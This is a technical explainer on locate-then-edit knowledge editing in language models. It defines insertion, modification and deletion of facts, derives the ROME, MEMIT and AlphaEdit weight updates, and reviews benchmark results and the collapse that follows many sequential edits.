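# Locate-then-edit methods and the existing fact they presuppose

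## What are insertion, modification and deletion of a fact?

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Language models learn many facts from their training text. Some of these facts go out of date, some were wrong from the start, and some, such as a private person's address, should not be in the model at all. Retraining is slow and expensive, so researchers have built tools, usually called "editors", that change one fact or a few thousand and are meant to leave the rest unchanged.

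The best-known editors, ROME and MEMIT, are locate-then-edit methods. They find the layers that seem to recall a fact and change the weights in those layers. People often say that such a method needs a fact to overwrite, so it suits changing a fact better than adding an unknown entity or deleting a fact. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "a fact to overwrite" means, and the literature is imprecise about that.

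Most of this work represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes an edit as (s, r, o → o*), where o* is the new object. A model does not take triples as input, so an experimenter turns the subject and relation into a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and reads the model's continuation. Many prompts fit the same triple.

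### The parts of a transformer

Locate-then-edit methods work on transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It always computes these probabilities, even when the training text contained nothing relevant.

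Each layer has two blocks, and adds the output of both to the hidden state. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt above, the hidden state at "of" can take in whatever the model has built up at "Needle". The MLP, or feed-forward block, handles each token separately. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write it as

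MLP(x) = ReLU(x W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

Here x is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W₁ acts as a pattern, and multiplying x by W₁ measures how well x matches each pattern. Each row of W₂ is a vector that the block adds to its output in proportion to the match. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed an influential interpretation of the block as a kind of memory, with the patterns in W₁ as keys and the rows of W₂ as values.

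Locate-then-edit methods use "key" and "value" in a slightly different sense. They edit only W₂, so the key is the whole vector that enters W₂ at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that comes out. Researchers still dispute whether any of this amounts to "storing" a fact. Zhang and colleagues mention critics who accept that MLP neurons show readable patterns but deny that they store knowledge in the usual sense.

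### Three operations on a fact

Zhang and colleagues give the definitions that most later work leans on. An editor F takes a model θ and a requested change, and returns an edited model θ′. Writing k for a piece of knowledge and ∅ for its absence, the operations are:

- insertion: θ′ = F(θ, {∅} → {k})
- modification: θ′ = F(θ, {k} → {k′})
- deletion, which they call erasure: θ′ = F(θ, {k} → {∅})

They split modification into amendment and disruption. Amendment corrects an answer that is wrong or out of date. Disruption deliberately makes the model give a false answer. Researchers do this when they want a test case that the training text cannot have supplied. Disruption is harder because a false object usually starts with a lower probability than the true one.

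A model always produces some next token, so ∅ can only mean that no particular object stands out for this subject and relation. The same problem arises with deletion, where ∅ is the intended result of the edit. In KnowEdit, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a deletion succeeds when the edited model answers "I don't know" to a question such as where John Smith lives. Strictly, that is a modification with a refusal as the new object, and the address may still be in the weights.

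The request alone also does not determine which operation an edit performs. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, point out that the same edit is a modification or an injection (their word for insertion) depending on what the model had stored before. For example, a request to make Inter Miami the team of the footballer Lionel Messi is a modification if the model's training text had Messi at Paris Saint-Germain, but an insertion if the model had stored no team for him. The editor receives the same triple in both cases.

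They also separate relations that take one object from relations that take several. A person has one date of birth, so inserting it fills an empty slot: (e, r, ∅) → (e, r, o*), where e is the subject. A person can have many siblings, so inserting one adds to a set that may already have members: (e, r, {o₁, …, oₙ}) → (e, r, {o₁, …, oₙ, o*}). If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson should remain his sibling too. An editor that treats every request as replacing the old object with the new one will get this wrong, even if it produces the new sibling's name correctly.

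People who build test sets seldom check which facts a given model holds, and instead guess from dates and popularity. For insertion, Cohen and colleagues sampled triples that had changed in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, during 250 days after July 2022, and assumed that an older model would lack them. For modification, they added subjects from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, because models often hold no facts about obscure subjects that could be modified. Both shortcuts are sensible, but neither guarantees that a particular model lacks the facts to be inserted or holds the facts to be modified.

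### What counts as an existing fact

"The model already has the fact" can mean that it recognises the subject, that it has an answer for this subject and relation, or that its answer is correct. Models meet some of these conditions but not others more often than one might expect.

Recognition concerns only the subject. To test for it, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They concede that a model might guess an attribute, or know the entity but not the attributes on the list. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases in which the company's model Claude recognises a person's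 name but has no other information about the person. The recognition can switch off Claude's default refusal to answer, and Claude then makes something up.

Having an answer is a matter of degree, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a way to measure it. Take a question q about subject s and relation r. Collect the phrasings of the object o ("NYC", "New York City") and a set of plausible wrong answers of the same type, here other cities. Then

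K_q = the share of (right, wrong) pairs in which the model scores the right answer higher

and the average of K_q over all phrasings of the question is K, the degree to which the model knows the fact. At K = 1 the object beats every rival under every phrasing. They use K for true facts, but nothing in the arithmetic requires o to be true. Put an outdated object in its place, and K measures how firmly the model holds the answer that an editor would have to displace.

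A model's answers are a poor guide to K. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models on about 1,700 questions and compared scores based on the models' own output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier that reads their hidden states. On average, the classifier found 40% more knowledge than the output probabilities did. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts. An experimenter who asked the model one of these questions once, got a wrong answer and classified the edit as an insertion would be mistaken.

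*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in much stronger models from behaviour alone. The paper says a model encodes a fact if it can usually complete it in at least one context close to the original Wikipedia text. The model knows the fact only if it also answers four questions about it, two in the ordinary direction and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning first. So for an obscure but old fact, a strong model may be in neither of the states k and ∅. This does not apply to events after the end of training, which the model has had no chance to encode.

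Correctness is the easiest of the three to test, and the oldest work relied on it. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) counts a model as knowing a fact when its top prediction for the missing object matches the true one. This test cannot distinguish a model with an outdated answer from a model with no answer, which is the distinction that matters for editing. WikiBigEdit, a benchmark by Thede, Roth and colleagues in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), has the same problem. It holds 506,035 question-answer pairs from changes in Wikidata between February and July 2024, and the models they tested failed on 82% of them. The changes include both updated and newly added facts, so the 82% doesn't show how many edits would be modifications and how many would be insertions.

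The Space Needle can illustrate all the cases. Suppose someone wants a model to place the tower in Paris. The model recognises the tower and correctly places it in Seattle, so this edit is a disruptive modification. If the model wrongly placed the tower in Portland and the edit changed the answer to Seattle, that would still be a modification, because the model would already have an answer to replace. Editors exist largely to fix wrong answers, so the claim that locate-then-edit methods presuppose an existing fact should not be taken to mean that the model's existing answer must be correct.

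Suppose the Space Needle appoints a resident poet, Dana Whitlock, this year. A model from last year recognises the Space Needle and can supply its city and height, but has no answer for (Space Needle, resident poet, ?). Adding Whitlock is an insertion on a known subject. Locate-then-edit methods should fail here if they need an old answer, but should work if they only need a subject that the model recognises.

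Suppose instead that a new tower, the Harrow Spire, opens, also in Seattle. The name was not in the model's training data, so adding (Harrow Spire, city, Seattle) is an insertion on an unknown subject. The slot may still not look empty, because the model could well answer "London" under several phrasings, Harrow being a London suburb. That answer would be a guess from part of the name, but an edit would still have to override it.

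Deletion removes a fact, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle), so that the model no longer holds an answer. Deletion presupposes an existing fact whatever editor one uses, because there must be something to remove. It is much less clear how the edited model should respond to the prompt afterwards. The model could refuse or spread its probability over many cities, but naming Portland would only replace one answer with another.

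### How often each operation comes up

The mix of operations matters because an editor that can only modify facts would miss many updates. In *WikiFactDiff*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) measured this mix by comparing Wikidata on 4 January 2021 with Wikidata on 27 February 2023. They grouped triples that share a subject and a relation, and used hand-written rules, mostly about start and end dates, to label each triple as new, obsolete or static. They discarded groups where the change was unclear. The combination of labels in a group determines the type of update.

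| Type of update | What happened | Updates | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Replace an object | One triple became obsolete and one new triple took its place | 32,875 | 10.0% |
| Add a relation | A known subject gained a relation, such as a date of death | 155,105 | 47.3% |
| Add an entity | The subject itself was new, such as ChatGPT | 132,857 | 40.5% |
| Add an object | A new object joined one that still holds | 1,533 | 0.5% |
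| Archive | A fact stopped being true and nothing replaced it | 2,798 | 0.9% |
| Other | Rarer mixtures | 2,520 | 0.8% |
| Total | | 327,688 | 100% |

Nearly nine in ten updates are insertions, split roughly evenly between known and new subjects. A tenth are plain replacements, the case that editing papers mostly study. For their experiments, Ammar Khodja and colleagues kept only one in fourteen of the replacements that concerned population figures. This cut the set of replacements from 32,875 to 10,412, so about 24,000 of the original replacements must have been new population counts.

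The exact proportions should be treated with some caution because they come from a database with gaps. Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that an "added" relation on an obscure subject may have been true all along and merely missing from Wikidata in 2021. They were stricter about new entities, requiring a creation date after the first snapshot. A single new entity also produces several updates, one for each relation, so the 132,857 updates come from a smaller number of new entities. Even with these caveats, replacement is still far from the common case.

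The dataset also shows that the label "replacement" doesn't always fit what an actual model has learned. Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured GPT-J, an open model whose training data predates the new facts, before and after editing. Before any edit, GPT-J already gave the new object a higher probability than the obsolete one in 44.6% of the 10,412 cases, and on average the obsolete object led by only 1.4 percentage points. In many of these cases, the model had no firm old answer to replace. After editing with ROME, the new object led by an average of 95.5 points on the prompt used for the edit, which is too high for many of the edits to have failed. On reworded prompts the lead was 59.5 points. This is some evidence that the method doesn't need an old answer, though it leaves new entities untested.

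Ammar Khodja and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, existing algorithms and datasets cover only replacement, and only for existing entities. They leave the other types of update to new algorithms. This was close to true for datasets. CounterFact, the test set released with ROME, has 21,919 updates by their count, and every one replaces an object. But Cohen and colleagues had already included recent facts as insertions in 2023. The claim about algorithms is an assumption, since the *WikiFactDiff* experiments tested existing editors only on replacements.

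Recent papers still define editing as replacement. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) starts from an "outdated triple" whose object the editor replaces, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) defines an edit as a step from (s, r, o) to (s, r, o*). This notation may partly explain the belief that editors need an old fact, because it includes an old object o whether or not the model has stored one.

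### How researchers score an edit, and the families of editors

Edit success is how often the edited model gives the new answer, o*. The strict version counts an edit as successful only if o* is the model's top answer. A looser version, common in work on ROME, requires only that o* has become more probable than the old object o. An insertion has no old object, so the experimenter has to choose another object to compare with o* or use the strict version. Scores for insertion and modification may therefore not be comparable.

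Generalization measures whether the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded. Zhang and colleagues count it as part of edit success because, they argue, an editor should change the fact rather than just one sentence about it. Most other work reports it separately.

Specificity, which many papers call locality, is whether facts that should not change stay the same. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of unrelated prompts x for which f*(x) = f(x), where f is the model before the edit and f* the model after. An unchanged answer counts even if it is wrong. The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the prompts. If an edit changes Albert Einstein from a physicist to a biologist, a question about Isaac Newton's field is a much harder test than a question about the population of Japan.

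Portability is whether a model can reason from an edited fact to its consequences. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the measure, which tests whether the edit carries over to other names for the subject, to the reversed relation, and to questions one step of reasoning away. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France.

The editors themselves fall into a few families:

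- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact, and often damages unrelated facts along the way.
- Meta-learning methods train a second network to predict the weight change that an edit needs.
- Memory-based methods keep edits outside the original weights and bring them in when a prompt seems to call for them; SERAC, GRACE and WISE work this way.
- In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights untouched, as IKE does with a set of worked demonstrations.
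- Locate-then-edit methods, among them ROME, MEMIT and the later AlphaEdit, compute a change to the weights of chosen MLP layers directly.

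## How do ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a model's weights?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They built it to test a hypothesis about where language models store facts, and did not intend it as a practical tool for large-scale changes. It edits one fact at a time. The later methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit keep most of ROME's steps, so this section uses a single ROME edit as a worked example. The edit changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris in GPT-2 XL, an open model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

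Researchers choose which layer of the model to edit before they edit any facts. For each fact, ROME then computes a key that stands for the subject, a value that produces the new answer, and a change to the layer's weights that makes the layer return that value for that key.

### Choosing the layer with causal tracing

Causal tracing is an experiment to find which hidden states a model's answer depends on. The experimenter runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

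1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every hidden state. GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
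3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again, but at one token and one layer puts back the hidden state from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information that the answer depends on.

Write P for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P* for the corrupted run, and P*(h) for the run that restores hidden state h. Then

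total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state recovered up to 8.7 of these points on average. This peak was at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name. (Their appendix gives 15.0% as the restored probability, which would make the peak about 6.5 points, so the exact height is a bit uncertain.)

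Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was the peak at the subject's last token, "Needle", which the model processes before it has read "is in downtown".

Further tests pointed to the MLP blocks. Restoring the output of one MLP block had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When they froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers no longer helped. This suggests that these early states matter because the MLP blocks above process them.

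From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add vectors that carry its attributes. Attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Some subjects did not fit the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the important token was "Mitsubishi", and the last token contributed little.

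They chose layer 18, the centre of the MLP effect, and edited there for every fact, so changing a fact such as the Space Needle's location doesn't require tracing it first. When they tried ROME at many layers and tokens, edits generalized best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, in line with the tracing. This agreement is less secure than it looked in 2022. Later work by Peter Hase and colleagues, cited in *Navigating the Dual Facets* (Lin, Beigi and colleagues, 2024), addresses the limits of causal tracing as a guide to which layer to edit.

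### The layer as a memory

ROME changes only the second weight matrix of the MLP block at layer 18. This matrix is W₂ in the earlier formula, but papers on ROME call it W and write vectors as columns, so the layer computes Wk = v for a key k and its value v. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 components and a value has 1,600.

Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. Put many keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the matching values as the columns of V. Then W is a memory for these pairs if

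WK ≈ V

Multiplying W by any of the keys returns roughly the right value. When there are many more key-value pairs than a key has components, no single matrix can map every key exactly to its value, so the natural choice is the W that minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖².

### The key: which subject

The key k* stands for the Space Needle. To get it, ROME runs text that ends in "Space Needle" through the model and records the vector that enters W at the last token. This vector varies with the words before the name, so ROME averages it over several random prefixes:

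k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject's name, xⱼ is the j-th prefix, N is the number of prefixes, and k(xⱼ + s) is the vector that the model produces for the combined text. GPT-2 XL generates the prefixes itself. The paper's main text mentions 50 prefixes, but its description of the implementation gives 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Averaging over prefixes helps moderately, since the overall score on Meng and colleagues' own benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1 without them.

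The relation does not affect this step. Attention only passes information forwards, so the words after "Needle" cannot change the vector at "Needle". A question about the tower's height therefore produces the same kind of key as a question about its city.

### The value: which answer

The value v* is the vector that layer 18 should return for this key so that the model answers "Paris". There is no formula for it. ROME searches for it by gradient descent, which means adjusting a trial vector z in small steps that reduce a loss. At each step, ROME overwrites the MLP output at "Needle" with z, lets the later layers run as usual, and looks at the model's predictions. The loss is

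L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z[o* | xⱼ + p] + λ · KL(P_z[· | p′] ‖ P[· | p′])

and v* is the z that makes it smallest.

In the first term, p is the prompt about the Space Needle's city, o* is the new object, "Paris", and P_z is the probability that the model assigns when z is in place. The term is zero if "Paris" has a probability of 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. It also uses random prefixes so that the new answer does not depend on one particular context.

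The second term preserves what else the model associates with the subject. Its prompt p′ is "Space Needle is a", which a model might complete with "tower" or "landmark". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities with z in place are from those of the unchanged model, and λ sets how much this difference counts. Without such a term, the search could find a vector that gets the model to say "Paris" by making it treat the Space Needle as a French restaurant. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift". They saw it when they used a form of fine-tuning to teach GPT-2 XL that Liberty Island is in Scotland, and the model began to describe the island as a university campus.

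The search takes at most 20 steps and ends early once the loss reaches 0.05. If the second term is close to zero, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95% for "Paris". At this point ROME has a key and a value but has not yet changed any of the model's weights.

### The weight change

ROME now needs a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and otherwise behaves as much like W as possible. The derivation starts by assuming that W is already the best least-squares fit to its existing pairs K and V. Any such matrix satisfies the normal equation of least squares:

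W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The new matrix should also make ‖ŴK − V‖² as small as possible, but under the condition that Ŵk* = v* holds exactly. The standard method for minimising under a condition, Lagrange multipliers, gives almost the same equation with one extra term:

Ŵ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Λ is a column of 1,600 unknown numbers, one for each component of the value. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C as shorthand for KKᵀ, this leaves

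(Ŵ − W) C = Λk*ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C, which is symmetric, gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find Λ, substitute this into the condition Ŵk* = v*. The result is Wk* + Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) = v*, and so

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator is the gap between the value the layer should return for the Space Needle and the value it returns now, Wk*. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that it closes the gap exactly. The row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines how strongly the update affects the layer's output for a given key. The update is one column times one row, so it has rank one, which gives ROME its name. It may change most of W's roughly ten million entries, but only 8,000 numbers determine it.

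The matrix C describes which kinds of key the layer usually receives. As a made-up example, let keys have two components and values only one, with W = (1, 1) and k* = (1, 1), so that the layer returns 2. The edit should make it return 4. Suppose the first component is usually larger in keys from ordinary text, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and Λ is 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. The change to W is (0.4, 1.6), which falls mostly on the component that is usually smaller. The new matrix, (1.4, 2.6), returns 4 for k*. Adding 1 to both components of W would also have returned 4, but would have added a squared error of 5 on the existing keys rather than 3.2. Because the error is not zero, the edit also changes the layer's output for other keys.

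Nobody has a list of the keys a model has stored, so ROME estimates C from ordinary text. Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys at the edited layer, from all kinds of tokens, not only names. The values V are not needed, because they cancelled in the derivation. The scale of C doesn't matter either, because it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the full update.

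This preparation can be slow, but it happens only once per model. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that MEMIT's developers used about 44 million keys for each layer, which takes 36 hours on one graphics processor for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. C has an inverse only if the sample contains at least as many independent keys as a key has components, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. In Gupta, Lu and colleagues' tests, a sample two to ten times this minimum, under 0.3% of the original number, worked about as well.

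Once C is ready, a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds. When the edited model processes "Space Needle", layer 18 outputs a vector close to v*, and later layers turn this into "Paris". The edit works in only one direction. A prompt that asks for Seattle's iconic landmark relies on a separate association, which would need its own edit.

### CounterFact and the original scores

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset in which every edit replaces a true fact with a false one, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The false object is always of the same kind as the true one, in this case another city. They chose false facts because, in older tests, the model often already assigned a high probability to the new fact.

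Each record includes two rewordings of the prompt and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects for which the original object is true. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, a neighbourhood prompt might be about the Louvre, which should stay in Paris. Edit success and generalization use the looser test, which only requires the new object to become more probable than the old one. Specificity requires the old object to stay more probable than the new one on the neighbourhood prompts.

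The table has the results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL, with each edit tested separately. MEND is a meta-learning editor.

| Editor | Edit success (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

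The other editors either failed to carry the new fact over to reworded prompts or spread it to neighbouring subjects. ROME largely avoided both problems. Its edits also affected free text. After ROME changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after ROME edits with texts generated after limited fine-tuning. They more often found ROME's texts consistent with the new fact, but also somewhat less fluent.

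These scores made ROME the standard point of comparison, but they are now mostly of historical interest. They come from a small 2019 model with a single edit, scored on the looser test.

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their editor, MEMIT, replaces ROME's exact condition with a compromise. Let K₀ and M₀ hold the layer's existing keys and values, and let K₁ and M₁ hold the new ones, with one column for each edit. MEMIT looks for the matrix that makes the sum of two errors as small as possible:

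‖ŴK₀ − M₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − M₁‖²

The first part preserves old pairs and the second stores new ones. Write W₀ for the original matrix and Δ for the change. The normal equation for all the pairs together is

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

As in ROME, the original matrix satisfies W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ, and subtracting this leaves

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The residual R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the gap between the values the layer should return for the new keys and those it returns now. C₀ corresponds to ROME's C. MEMIT estimates C₀ as λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, and unlike in ROME, the scale of C₀ matters. With a larger λ, the edit preserves old behaviour better but stores the new facts less completely. A typical value of λ is 15,000.

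*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with the new fact as a strict condition in ROME and as a squared error in MEMIT. For a single edit, the MEMIT formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by q / (1 + q), where q is k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. So MEMIT changes the weights in the same direction but by less, and the layer's output doesn't fully reach the target. In the made-up case above, q is 1.25, and the layer would return about 3.1 instead of 4. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that, for small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better and MEMIT was slightly more specific.

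MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller weight changes tend to do less damage. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the hidden state z that the model should have at the subject's last token after layer 8, by a search much like ROME's. It then works upwards from layer 3. At layer l, it computes the remaining gap between z and the current hidden state at layer 8, and asks the layer to supply this fraction of it:

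1 / (8 − l + 1)

Layer 3 therefore takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys and the gap after each layer because changing one layer alters the input to later layers.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT on 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. MEMIT made all the edits together and reached 98.9% edit success, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity. ROME made them one after another and scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level because each score comes from comparing two objects. ROME worked well up to 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32.

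### AlphaEdit: keeping old keys out of the update

MEMIT trades off preserving old facts against storing new ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this tradeoff by allowing only changes that have no effect on the old keys. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as K₀ and look for directions in which these keys have no component, which together form the null space of K₀. A weight change that responds only to these directions cannot alter the layer's output for any key in K₀.

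To find these directions, AlphaEdit breaks K₀K₀ᵀ down into eigenvectors, which are directions, and eigenvalues, which measure how heavily the keys use each direction. It keeps the directions with eigenvalues close to zero as the columns of a matrix Û, and forms the projection

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a change Δ by P removes every part of it that responds to a used direction. This gives ΔPK₀ = 0, and therefore (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. With the old keys protected in this way, AlphaEdit no longer needs the preservation term. It chooses Δ to make the following sum as small as possible:

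‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

V₁ holds the new values, which MEMIT's formula calls M₁. The middle term keeps the change small, and the last one protects the keys K_p of earlier edits. The solution is

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. In the made-up case, suppose the old keys used only the first component. Leaving aside the term that keeps the change small, AlphaEdit would change W by (0, 2). The layer would return 4 for k* and exactly what it returned before for every old key.

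Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On LLaMA3, an open model with eight billion parameters, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% edit success and MEMIT 65.7%. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6%, so AlphaEdit's advantage was mostly in specificity, at 75.5% against MEMIT's 63.6%.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the algebra. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats any up to 0.01 as zero, and the keys represent only a sample of what the model knows. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the projection is therefore approximate and that the resulting error builds up over repeated edits. Even in the original experiment, specificity on LLaMA3 fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

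### What happens after many edits

New facts arrive over time, so a practical editor has to work on a model it has already edited. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to the same model. At first, new edits kept succeeding while the model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its general ability. Then a single "disabling edit" would ruin the model. With ROME, this happened somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits. Disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

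A programming error caused some of the sudden failures. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that even one ROME edit could wreck a model, mostly when the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the disabling edits to the original code, which used two different key vectors where the derivation has only k*. The denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is always positive when both keys are the same, but using two different keys can bring it close to zero, which makes the update very large. A corrected version, r-ROME, makes far smaller changes.

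The correction did not fully solve the problem for subjects at the start of a prompt. The first token has no text before it and gets an unusual vector, so a key averaged over prefixes does not match it well. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested a version of ROME that used only prefixed keys. The models no longer collapsed, but edits to these subjects often failed unless the test prompt also began with a random prefix.

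The slower decline has a different cause. Lin and colleagues edited LLaMA-2-7B and tracked its average score on eight general benchmarks. The score stayed near 33 after 10 edits with either method, but after 100 it was 18.3 with ROME and 3.1 with MEMIT. The newest ROME edit still worked about 93% of the time, but only about half of all the edits made so far did. So testing each edit right after making it can miss most of the damage.

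Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the decline as a feedback loop. If C is set aside for simplicity, the squared size of the weight matrix after edit n is

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k*‖²

where v_old is the layer's output for the key before the edit and v_new is the value that the search found. The new values tend to be longer vectors than the old ones, so each edit enlarges the matrix. A larger matrix then leads the search to still longer values, and growth becomes roughly exponential. Their remedy is to shrink each new value to a standard length measured on the unedited model. This lets a model take more than four times as many edits before it collapses.

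AlphaEdit delays the decline too, but not indefinitely. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, edit success had fallen to about 49% on all four models they tested. GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, but they could not rule out a fault in the evaluation. The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the design of these models breaks assumptions in the editing procedure. Gemma-2, for instance, rescales the output of each MLP block, so changing the weights no longer changes that output proportionally.

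Making edits one at a time is a bigger obstacle than the number of facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3, while a single batch of 10,000 still worked. They prove that in the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits if each update ignores the earlier ones, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number if each update protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit's does. With batch editing, the growth stays below a fixed limit.

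They then derive a way to process edits one at a time that gives the same weights as a single batch. The method keeps a running sum of the keys and measures every residual against the original weights. The equivalence is exact for one layer but only approximate when edits to one layer affect the next, as in MEMIT. On Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, this version of MEMIT still had 91.3% edit success after 10,000 CounterFact edits, counting an edit as successful if the new object was the model's top answer. General benchmark scores fell by only a few points. Generalization was much lower, at 49.0%, and specificity was 8.8% on a stricter measure than the original. Both were already low after the first 1,000 edits, at 54.4% and 11.3%, so most of that weakness is not due to the length of the sequence.

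## Which steps take an existing fact for granted?

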